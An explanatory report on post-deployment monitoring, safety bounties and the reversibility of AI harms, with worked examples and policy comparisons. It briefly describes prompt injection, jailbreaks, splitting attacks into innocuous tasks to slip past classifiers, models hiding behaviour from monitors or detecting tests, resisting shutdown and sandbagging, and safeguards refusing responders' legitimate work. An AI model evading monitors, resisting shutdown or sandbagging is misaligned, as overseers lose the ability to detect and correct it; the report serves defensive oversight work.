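# Post-deployment monitoring and bug bounties as safeguards for reversible harms from AI systems

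## What are bug bounties and post-deployment monitoring?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about an AI system's behaviour, use and effects once it is in use. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults in its products, provided the reports meet its published rules. A safety bounty is a bug bounty for harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system, rather than for ordinary security flaws such as one in a login page. AI developers use these methods to find faults they missed before release.

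Deployment means making an AI system available for real use, whether to the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described it as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world, and therefore in the risk it may pose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the post-deployment period from when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". The report uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of the system and the components it directly interacts with, from automatic tracking to field studies.

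Developers test their systems before release, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons to keep monitoring them afterward. Most tests run in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

### Faults and safeguards

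The main way to look for faults before release is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The practice comes from computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find weaknesses in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods.

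The testers look for flaws, which are properties of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not they have yet done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A flaw can exist for months before any incident, and that is the best time to find it.

Many of the flaws that worry developers are ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI agent reads to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. One common defence is a classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs, such as by marking them harmful or harmless, so that the system can block them or staff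 can review them.

According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, the success rate of prompt injection had been falling, but sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, others may still work.

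How much a developer can do after release depends heavily on how it releases the model. A developer that hosts a model keeps its parameters (the numbers set by training) on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the provider can then limit how fast anyone uses the system, which makes some large-scale abuse harder, and can forbid malicious use in its terms and take violators to court. They also noted that an attacker might reconstruct a hosted model from its answers, and that it was unclear how well a provider could tell malicious use from legitimate use.

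That second difficulty persists. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its infrastructure. Its responders first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that those models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards, working as designed, treated as offensive cyber activity. The responders finished the work with a model on Hugging Face's own machines.

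The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes that people have already adapted several open-weight image models to generate illegal content. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the review that Bengio chairs, says that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The 2025 edition put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an ability that a developer can monitor and withdraw today may exist in uncontrolled copies fairly soon.

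### One fault from appearance to remedy

Monitoring and bug bounties are part of the same cycle, in which someone detects a fault, staff judge its severity, the developer corrects it, and those affected get a remedy. An invented case shows the work each step involves.

An online shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days. Its chatbot runs on a hosted model rented from an AI company, and the shop's engineers write the instructions that contain the store's rules. On 1 March they load a new version, and the chatbot then sometimes tells customers they have 60 days. On 2 March a customer asks about returns, reads "60 days" and buys a pair of boots.

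If the shop monitors its chatbot, a classifier might compare a daily sample of answers with the written returns policy and flag the mismatch on 4 March. If the shop offers a bounty, and if its rules cover wrong answers at all, an outsider who has read the policy might question the chatbot and report the error that same week. Without either safeguard, the shop has to wait for a complaint. Complaints about this kind of error come late, because the customer has no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer until 10 April, when she tries to return the boots 39 days after buying them and the returns desk refuses.

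Staff then judge the severity, a step that security teams call triage. They first reproduce the fault by asking the chatbot the same question fifty times, because its answers vary and a single correct reply would prove little. It gives the wrong figure twenty times. They search the logs for everyone who received that figure and find a few dozen customers if they look on 4 March, or 400 if they look on 10 April. They also trace the fault to a clumsy sentence in the shop's own instructions. If the rented model had caused it, the shop would have needed the AI company to act. They rate the fault as moderate because the sums are small and the shop can repay them.

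The next step is a deployment correction, which is a change to a released system, or to access to it, made in response to a discovered danger. The quickest is a rollback, in which the engineers restore February's instructions. They could also send every refund question to a human until they have rewritten and tested the new version. Either way, they ask their fifty questions again, because a correction is effective only once the wrong answer has gone. The time from a fault's first effect on users to its effective correction is the exposure window. It lasts three days if a flag on 4 March leads to a rollback the next day, and forty days if a complaint on 10 April leads to a rollback the day after that.

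None of this helps the customers who have already read the wrong answer, so the shop writes to them, honours the 60 days and refunds the boots. Some people are still left with harm after the correction and the remedies, which is called residual harm. For example, one man threw his shoes away when the returns desk refused them. Another customer used the chatbot without logging in, so the shop has no address for her.

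Suppose instead that the fault was in an open-weight model that hundreds of shops had downloaded. The model's developer would see none of the conversations and would depend on the shops, or on outsiders, to report the problem. It could publish a corrected model but could not make anyone install it.

### Where the two methods came from

Both methods began in ordinary software. Outside experts searched published programs and hardware for security holes, and companies at first treated them as adversaries. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how that hostility gave way to bug bounties and responsible disclosure. The researcher is paid and can work openly, and the company has time to fix the fault before the public learns of it. Companies usually pay more for more severe bugs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that a researcher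 with no such channel can publish the bug at once or sell it to somebody else.

Monitoring has a similar history. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 software engineers were settling on a set of practices called DevOps, which build automated testing into every stage of producing and running a program. Engineers later adapted these practices to machine learning, but Rao and colleagues caution that the resulting tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

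In an appendix to the 2018 report on malicious use of AI, Brundage and colleagues raised the idea of extending bug bounties to AI but made no recommendation. They asked whether existing bounties were likely to extend to AI, whether anyone should expect or encourage AI vendors to pay for reports of AI-specific exploits, and whether governments or charities could pay where a vendor would not or could not, as with popular open-source tools. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system. That question is still relevant. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a trained model's behaviour arises from a vast number of parameters together, so there may be no single place to repair.

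*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* went further two years later and recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety. It argued that people outside a company had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems and report them. Much of what the public knew about these problems came from journalists, civil society organisations and academics. As an example, the report cited Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients.

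The authors noted limits to the analogy with software. Security researchers had norms, though no consensus, on how long to give a company before publicly disclosing a flaw it did not know about, and AI had nothing comparable. Developers would have to set payment rates by severity, decide how to assess submissions and when to disclose them, and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. The authors suggested that a company should sometimes pay for a report even when it has no fix, because accurate documentation is itself useful to users. They also warned that bounties could not ensure that a system was safe, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance. A bounty that brings in no reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, since few competent people may have looked.

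Early trials of AI bounties focused on bias. In July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists later ones, including one from the US Department of Defense for large language models. AI companies have since opened their own bounties. Soon after the Twitter contest, Avin and colleagues insisted that such schemes do not shift the burden away from developers, who should also put more resources into finding faults before release.

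The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues gave monitoring a more definite role in release decisions. It focused on extreme risks, meaning damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper proposed that developers release a model in stages and widen access as evidence of its safety accumulates. Developers would keep evaluating the model after release because users would find unanticipated applications and prompts, and because the developers themselves would keep updating the model or connecting it to new tools. Staff would monitor inputs and outputs, collect incident reports and design new tests based on what they saw. Shevlane and colleagues called the ideal "continuous deployment review", under which the developer could adjust or end a deployment at any time.

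Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found agreement that AI systems need monitoring after deployment, but few settled methods and little shared vocabulary.

### Harm that comes before the correction

Shevlane and colleagues did not expect review after release to be enough on its own. Their first line of defence was to avoid training a model that combined dangerous abilities with a disposition to misuse them. They wrote that even a restricted, small-scale deployment of a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could pose extreme risk. Stopping that deployment promptly might still not prevent the harm.

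The same difficulty arises at a much smaller scale. Suppose the invented shop sells cleaning products, and its chatbot tells a customer she can safely mix two that together give off poisonous gas. The shop's staff could detect this fault and roll back the chatbot as quickly as they could for the fault about refunds. But they can refund a pair of boots, and they have no comparable remedy for a customer who has breathed the gas. A bounty hunter may occasionally find a fault before it hurts anyone, but neither bug bounties nor monitoring can guarantee that, because both are used on a system that people are already using. Whether they are adequate for a given fault therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the harm it does before it is fixed.

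## When is a harm from an AI system reversible?

A harm is reversible if someone can stop it and then substantially repair its effects on the people it harmed, at an acceptable cost and within an acceptable delay. This test is stricter than whether engineers can fix the system, because a company can restore a system and stop further harm without repairing the harm people have already suffered.

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions from company files. An update on Monday morning breaks a permission setting, which lets the assistant read personnel records. A colleague asks when Daniel will be back at work, and the assistant replies that he is in treatment for alcohol dependence. She tells four other people. By lunchtime the engineers have restored last week's settings. The company deletes the answer from the chat history and asks all five colleagues to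 keep the news to themselves, which they do. But the company cannot make them forget it, so Daniel returns to an office where five people know something he had chosen not to tell them.

One of these jobs can also be done without another. If the company had switched the assistant off for a month, it would have stopped the harm without restoring the system. If one colleague had forwarded the answer, the harm would have continued after the engineers restored the settings. A shop can refund customers every week while its chatbot keeps quoting the wrong returns policy.

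The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, treat stopping a harm and repairing it as separate responsibilities. Under Principle 19, a company that causes a harm should stop causing it. Under Principle 22, it should also provide for or cooperate in remedying harm that has already occurred. The commentary on Principle 25 lists forms a remedy can take, including apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, fines and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. Several of these do not restore the situation that existed before the harm. An apology might mean a great deal to Daniel, but there would still be a residual harm because his colleagues would still know about his treatment.

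The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), counts a serious incident as "resolved" once the developer has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). An incident in which somebody died can therefore be resolved, so the term doesn't show whether the harm was reversed.

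### How hard is a harm to undo?

Three properties matter most in judging whether a harm is reversible. The first is repairability, which is how much of the effect on people anyone could undo with enough time and money. The second is the delay and cost of repair, because a possible repair may come too late or cost more than anyone will pay. The third is spread, which is the number of people or copies the harm reaches before somebody corrects it.

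Whether a harm is reversible is a separate question from how severe it is. If an assistant leaks next week's canteen menu, the leak can't be undone, but it does little harm. If a payment system takes £50,000 from a family's account, the harm is serious, but the bank may be able to return the money the same afternoon.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, ranked eleven broad categories of harm from most to least irreversible. They put environmental harm first, because extinct species do not return, and financial or occupational harm last, because restitution, insurance, welfare or a new job can repair most of it. Reputational harm came fifth, because stigma can persist after a person is cleared. Digital harm came seventh; they noted that backups may recover lost data but the effects of surveillance remain, much as in Daniel's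 case.

The authors ranked the categories by judgement and did not measure how often people recover. The categories are also too broad to show how reversible a particular harm is. Bodily harm, for example, covers both a bruise and a death, and it ranks third, behind damage to physical infrastructure. It makes more sense to score individual harms. The scores below are rough judgements, from 1 (easiest to undo) to 3 (hardest).

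| Harm | Repairability | Delay and cost of repair | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong refund | 1: the shop can pay the difference | 1: a few days, and little beyond the sum owed | 1: one customer per wrong answer |
| A biased ranking of job applicants | 2: the employer can rank them again, but may have filled the jobs | 3: many applicants do not know they lost out | 3: everyone the system ranked |
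| A leaked document, such as a medical letter | 3: readers cannot unlearn it | 3: a search for copies may never end | 3: every reader can pass it on |
| A false accusation | 2: a retraction persuades some people | 2: the retraction is quick, but clearing a name is slow | 3: other people repeat it |
| A death | 3: no repair exists | 3: no delay or sum is enough | 1: one person per event |

Repairability has to come first, because a harm that nobody can repair is irreversible, however few people it reaches. Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, since a low score for spread cannot make up for the lack of any repair. The leaked letter would total nine and the death only seven, level with the false accusation and below the biased ranking. Where repair is possible, delay and cost determine whether it does much good for the person waiting for it, and spread determines how many times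 someone has to carry it out.

The details of a case can change its scores a lot. A leaked password would score 1 for repairability if its owner changed it before anyone used it. A false accusation may leave almost nothing to repair if it reaches one careful manager who checks it before acting, but if it leads to a year in prison, compensation cannot give the person that year back.

Someone also has to repair the harm. The United Nations principles do not require a company to provide a remedy for harm that it neither caused nor contributed to, even if a business relationship links the harm to its products. Suppose a recruiter misuses a rented model against its supplier's instructions and then goes bankrupt. The rejected applicants may then have no one to repair the harm, even if it is repairable.

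### Small harms that add up

Scoring harms one at a time can miss a permanent harm caused by many small reversible ones. For example, a benefits office's AI system might underpay a tenant with £150 in savings by £60 a week. If the office repays each shortfall after two weeks, it never owes her more than £120, and her savings cover the gap. If each repayment takes eight weeks, the debt can reach £480. She runs out of savings in the third week, misses her rent and may lose her flat before the money arrives. Repaying her in full would not get the flat back once another tenant has moved in.

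Small harms can add up to an irreversible one when they arrive faster than they are repaired and the person has some limit, such as her savings, beyond which the consequences change in kind. A shop could make a million refund errors, repay each one the next day, and leave its customers little more than annoyed. Under Principle 24 of the United Nations principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that a delayed response would make irremediable.

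A monitoring reviewer who sees only a single £60 error would reasonably rate it as minor. The reviewer would need the tenant's running total and the age of her oldest unpaid shortfall to see that she is about to lose her home.

Harms can also accumulate across people. If an AI system keeps adding invented quotations to a newspaper's archive, readers may stop trusting the archive even if the editors correct each quotation within the hour. Khan and Prithula judged that trust, culture and institutions can take decades to rebuild.

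### Reversible for whom?

A society can recover completely from a harm that is permanent for one of its members. Suppose a screening system confuses a 61-year-old teacher with a convicted man of the same name, and his school dismisses him. Four months later the screening company corrects its records. The school has hired a replacement, the pupils have had their lessons, and local employment figures look the same, but the teacher never works in a school again.

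Whether this harm counts as reversible depends on whose recovery the test measures. Under the United Nations principles, companies should understand "the specific impacts on specific people", so the teacher's loss would count. A test that measured only the labour market's recovery would miss it. A developer that relied only on society-wide tests could call almost any individual catastrophe recoverable, though such tests are useful for purposes like pandemic planning, where a government has to think in totals.

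Correcting a false belief may not reverse the harm it caused. A forged recording could mislead 20,000 voters a week before a close election and cause a candidate to lose. That loss would stand even if all of those voters learned the truth and changed their minds within a month.

### What the legal tests decide

Published tests of reversibility differ partly because they serve different decisions. Under the commentary on Principle 14 of the United Nations principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". A harm that nobody can remedy is therefore more severe, other things being equal. Severity influences how elaborate a company's safeguards should be, which harms it should address first and whether it should report formally on its risks. The principles do not forbid a product for risking irremediable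 harm, and they create no new obligations in international law.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter test for a narrower decision, which is whether to add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Uses on the list carry extra legal duties. Article 7(2) lists the factors that the European Commission must weigh, including how easily someone could correct or reverse the system's outcome. Under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easy to correct or reverse.

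The exclusion is a legal rule that applies however quickly people recover. A cut finger heals in a week, but it is a harm to health and so cannot count as easily reversible. A ranking that discriminates against women could not count either, even if the employer reran it the same afternoon. The advantage of the rule is that a developer cannot play down discrimination by promising to correct it in the next update. But a cut finger and a death count the same under this factor, so the Commission has to rely on the other factors in Article 7(2) to distinguish them.

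These tests also reflect a philosophical disagreement about how much reversibility matters. Khan and Prithula compared how eleven ethical theories treat it. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, give it great weight because reversible harms cause less lasting suffering. It matters much less in rights-based ethics, where violating a right is wrong whether or not a remedy follows. The AI Act's exclusion is closer to the rights-based view. The United Nations principles also concern rights, but they grade violations partly by whether anyone can remedy them, so a commitment to rights does not determine how much weight reversibility should get.

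The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists difficulty of reversal as one of six "contributing" characteristics of systemic risks. It covers permanent changes and also "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". The European Commission invites providers of general-purpose models to sign the code, and signatories use these characteristics, along with three essential ones, to identify systemic risks. The essential characteristics are that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products and services built on it.

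The wording takes account of delay and cost, so damage that would take fifty years to repair counts as irreversible even though repair is possible. But irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a systemic risk. The teacher's lost career would not qualify as a systemic risk on its own, because it is not specific to the most advanced models and does not affect the EU market. The code lists speed separately from difficulty of reversal, and describes it as the danger that a risk materialises faster than anyone can mitigate it.

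### How OpenAI sorts risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous capabilities, combines speed and irreversibility in one of its five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Under the other four criteria, the capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, evaluations must be able to measure it, and the harm must be both severe and "net new". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A harm is net new if nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.

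A harm can meet that last criterion either by happening too fast for anyone to intervene or by having no feasible remedy. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion in an afternoon would therefore meet it even if insurers and governments later repaid every loss. A gradual harm that people can repair would not, and correction after release has its best chance of working on such harms. All five criteria must hold together, so a single death is outside the framework even though it is irreversible. OpenAI says that its other safeguards cover many harms below the threshold.

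In 2025 three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI described AI self-improvement as "potentially irremediable" because AI research might accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. The company measures these capabilities before each deployment the framework covers. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, meaning it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. If it reaches "Critical", meaning it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

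A second group, the research categories, covers capabilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI studies these capabilities and may move them into the tracked group. It handles other risks through usage rules, instructions for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

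Monitoring also applies to tracked risks. One safeguard OpenAI describes is catching malicious users before they cause an unacceptable scale of harm. But when a tracked risk reaches the High threshold, the company must judge before deployment that its safeguards, including monitoring, are sufficient. OpenAI also acknowledges that it cannot rely only on experience from past deployments, since some of the harms it wants to prevent have never happened.

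### Why persuasion left the list

Persuasion was a tracked category until April 2025. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

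The framework gives two reasons for excluding persuasion. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing where AI-generated content comes from. It also wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The reference to severe harm suggests that it was severity, in which case the exclusion implies nothing about whether manipulation is reversible. If it was the last criterion, OpenAI would be claiming that people usually have time to respond to manipulation and some feasible way to repair the damage.

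That claim would be hard to defend for elections, as the forged recording shows. Severity is also a problematic basis, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and cause no measurable economic loss, and so fall below OpenAI's threshold, but few people would call it a minor harm.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* names four systemic risks that signatories must consider: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale cyberattacks. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so a campaign aimed at a single minister could fall within it.

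OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet these and Californian requirements and does include manipulation. Under this policy, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the company's other framework. The policy sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. The company believes that measures such as post-deployment monitoring may suit manipulation risks better than evaluations before deployment.

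There is a reasonable case for that view. The success of an influence operation depends on its audience, its timing and the number of fake accounts that spread it, and a laboratory test cannot reproduce all of these. Investigators can look for the accounts once they are active. A developer can still measure how persuasive a model is before release, and a sharp rise would be a good reason to strengthen the monitoring in advance.

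One way to measure a model's persuasiveness is to ask volunteers for their views on an issue before and after they discuss it with the model, and to compare the shift with that of volunteers who discussed something else. This would show how far the model can move opinion, but it would be less useful for judging whether the effects are reversible, because that depends on what people do after they are persuaded. For example, someone who makes a donation may be able to get the money back, but voters can't easily undo an election.

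Monitoring for this risk therefore has to find a campaign early enough for people to respond before the vote. If investigators find one three weeks before polling day, the company can close the accounts and officials can warn voters. Closing the accounts the day after the election can't change the votes already cast.

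## How do developers monitor AI systems after release?

Developers monitor a released AI system by examining single conversations, an account's history, patterns across many conversations, and the steps an AI agent takes during a task. They also collect user complaints and outside reports of incidents. These methods reveal different problems, some sooner than others, which affects whether anyone can still prevent or repair a harm.

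Suppose a fraudster running a romance scam asks a hosted chatbot for an affectionate letter from a widowed engineer who works on an oil rig. A novelist might make the same request, so the developer can't detect the scam from the letter alone.

### Classifiers during a conversation

The quickest check is a classifier that runs during the conversation. If it flags a message or answer, the system can refuse the request, end the conversation or switch to a different model. This can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible. Some developers pay outsiders to look for inputs that get past these classifiers.

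A classifier that reads only one conversation can't detect misuse spread across several, and attackers can exploit this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for a series of break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how they divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The fraudster's letter would get past a classifier for the same reason.

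A stricter classifier would stop more harmful requests, but it would also interfere with more innocent ones. For example, the biology safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can switch a user who asks a biology question to a less capable model, so a student with a homework question might get a worse answer. Anthropic has since updated the safeguards to reduce these false alarms substantially.

### Reviewing an account over time

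A reviewer who looked at the fraudster's whole account might find forty letters from the same engineer to forty different women, which would be much better evidence of a scam than any one letter.

Repeated flags also help developers distinguish misuse from chance errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. A user with fifty innocent conversations has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 2 in 100,000 chance of three or more. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and often they aren't. A security engineer who tests her employer's systems may set off the same false alarm every day, so a person still has to review what she is doing.

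Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' techniques, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts, and the company used the results to update its classifiers. It chose these 832 from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail on them, so the study can't show how common the techniques were among all the banned accounts or among attackers Anthropic never caught.

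Account review also fails when attackers use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys, the codes that let a company's software use a hosted model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A reviewer can mistake such activity for a sudden change in a legitimate customer's habits.

### Patterns across many conversations

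Account review works best when staff know which accounts to look at. A developer can find problems that nobody thought to look for by grouping conversations by subject and studying the groups. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this, in 2024.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, explains how Clio works. A model extracts the main points of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations). Finally, a model grades each remaining group's summary for privacy, from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

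If 300 fraudsters began asking an AI system for romantic letters in the voice of lonely oil-rig engineers, an analyst using Clio might notice the new group of conversations. But to protect individuals' privacy, Clio would discard a group that contained only one person's conversations, so the analyst would not see one fraudster's requests for forty such letters. The developer would need another way to detect that misuse.

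Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers acknowledged other limits. The developers could not be certain what users intended or observe the full effects on society, and the patterns they found might not hold for other AI systems. In a separate analysis of user data, Chatterji and colleagues also published aggregated results instead of individual conversations.

### Following an agent through a task

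An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Monitoring the whole session means checking whether these steps make sense together. For example, an agent asked to tidy a shared folder might open the payroll file, copy it and attach the copy to an email. Each step could be appropriate in another task, but together they do not fit this one. A fast enough monitor can pause the agent before it sends the email.

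Monitoring an agent takes much more work than checking a single answer. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that long agent tasks were particularly expensive to monitor. The records of a task may also be on several companies' machines, so a developer might know that its model requested a file but not what another company's software did with it. Some researchers predict that developers will have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep their agents easy to monitor.

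Models that can detect a test may also detect monitoring. If they do, a record with no problems would show only how they behave when they detect that they are being monitored.

### Complaints and outside reports

With these methods, the developer would not learn that a woman in Leeds has sent £8,000 to a scammer posing as an engineer. She could report it herself, but she may not know that a chatbot wrote the letters or which company made the chatbot.

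Even people who know which system harmed them may not complain. The workshop participants expected most users to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is working well.

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, mainly from news coverage, and each has its own criteria for what to include. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

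Outside data are not always independent of the developer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise news. Its entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is about Anthropic's analysis of the 832 banned accounts. Citing the entry as confirmation of that analysis would count the same evidence twice.

### Why most alarms are false

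Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in a million is harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

Suppose a detector screens 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of those, but it also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000. Only about one alarm in 1,050 is genuine. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, or nearly 17,000 hours in total.

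A second review stage can reduce this workload if, for instance, a slower, more accurate model rechecks every flagged conversation, keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| The detector raises an alarm | 95 | about 100,000 |
| The second model keeps the alarm | about 86 | about 1,000 |

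About one alarm in 13 is now genuine, and 23 people could check all the alarms. However, the developer misses about 14 harmful conversations a day instead of five.

These results assume that the second model corrects most of the detector's mistakes. If both models misclassify crime novels as real plans, the second might dismiss only 80% of the false alarms. About 20,000 would remain, and the developer would need more than 400 reviewers.

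The detector's alarms would also be more reliable for a riskier group of users. If one in 1,000 of their conversations were harmful, a million conversations would produce 950 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half would be genuine. This is a good reason to use an account's history to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

The second review takes time, which matters little if the harm is a wrong refund that the shop can correct next week. But if the answer could help someone poison a relative, the system would have to withhold it until the review was over, which would delay about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, or one in every 1,000.

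### What NIST found

The report by Rao and colleagues, released by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, covers many difficulties besides false alarms. Its three workshops drew 33 federal employees, 26 outside specialists and, at the largest, 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by subject, and the team arrived at six categories of monitoring.

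| Category | Main question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Staff often have no reliable set of correct answers to check against |
| Operations | Does the service run consistently? | Records are spread over many machines |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | Developers know little about who their users are or what they intend |
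| Security | Can people attack or misuse the system? | A model may hide bad behaviour from its monitors |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not check whether users break their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people broadly? | A small harm to each of thousands of people may not show up in any single report |

Some problems affected every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for what to measure and how. They described monitoring as expensive and qualified staff as hard to find. Systems also changed so quickly that monitoring methods could become outdated. Developers often did not know how their business customers used a model, because the customers did not monitor that use or did not share what they found.

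One participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had detected something unusual. Others asked who was responsible for resolving incidents. These gaps matter if a company relies on correcting faults after release, because detecting a fault does not help if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues thought this might mean researchers had neglected the subject. They relied on papers and notes of what people said, and did not test any monitoring methods. Their report is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how often monitoring fails.

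### Why incident counts need a measure of use

Participants also complained that incident data depended too much on the news. But even a complete count could mislead, because wider use of AI can increase the number of incidents on its own. To tell whether a system is becoming more dangerous, analysts also need to know its exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this approach from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations. The researchers tested it on conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage these thoughts or acts.

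They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million were harmful, and about 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million were harmful. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. The average conversation had become safer, but an analyst with only the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

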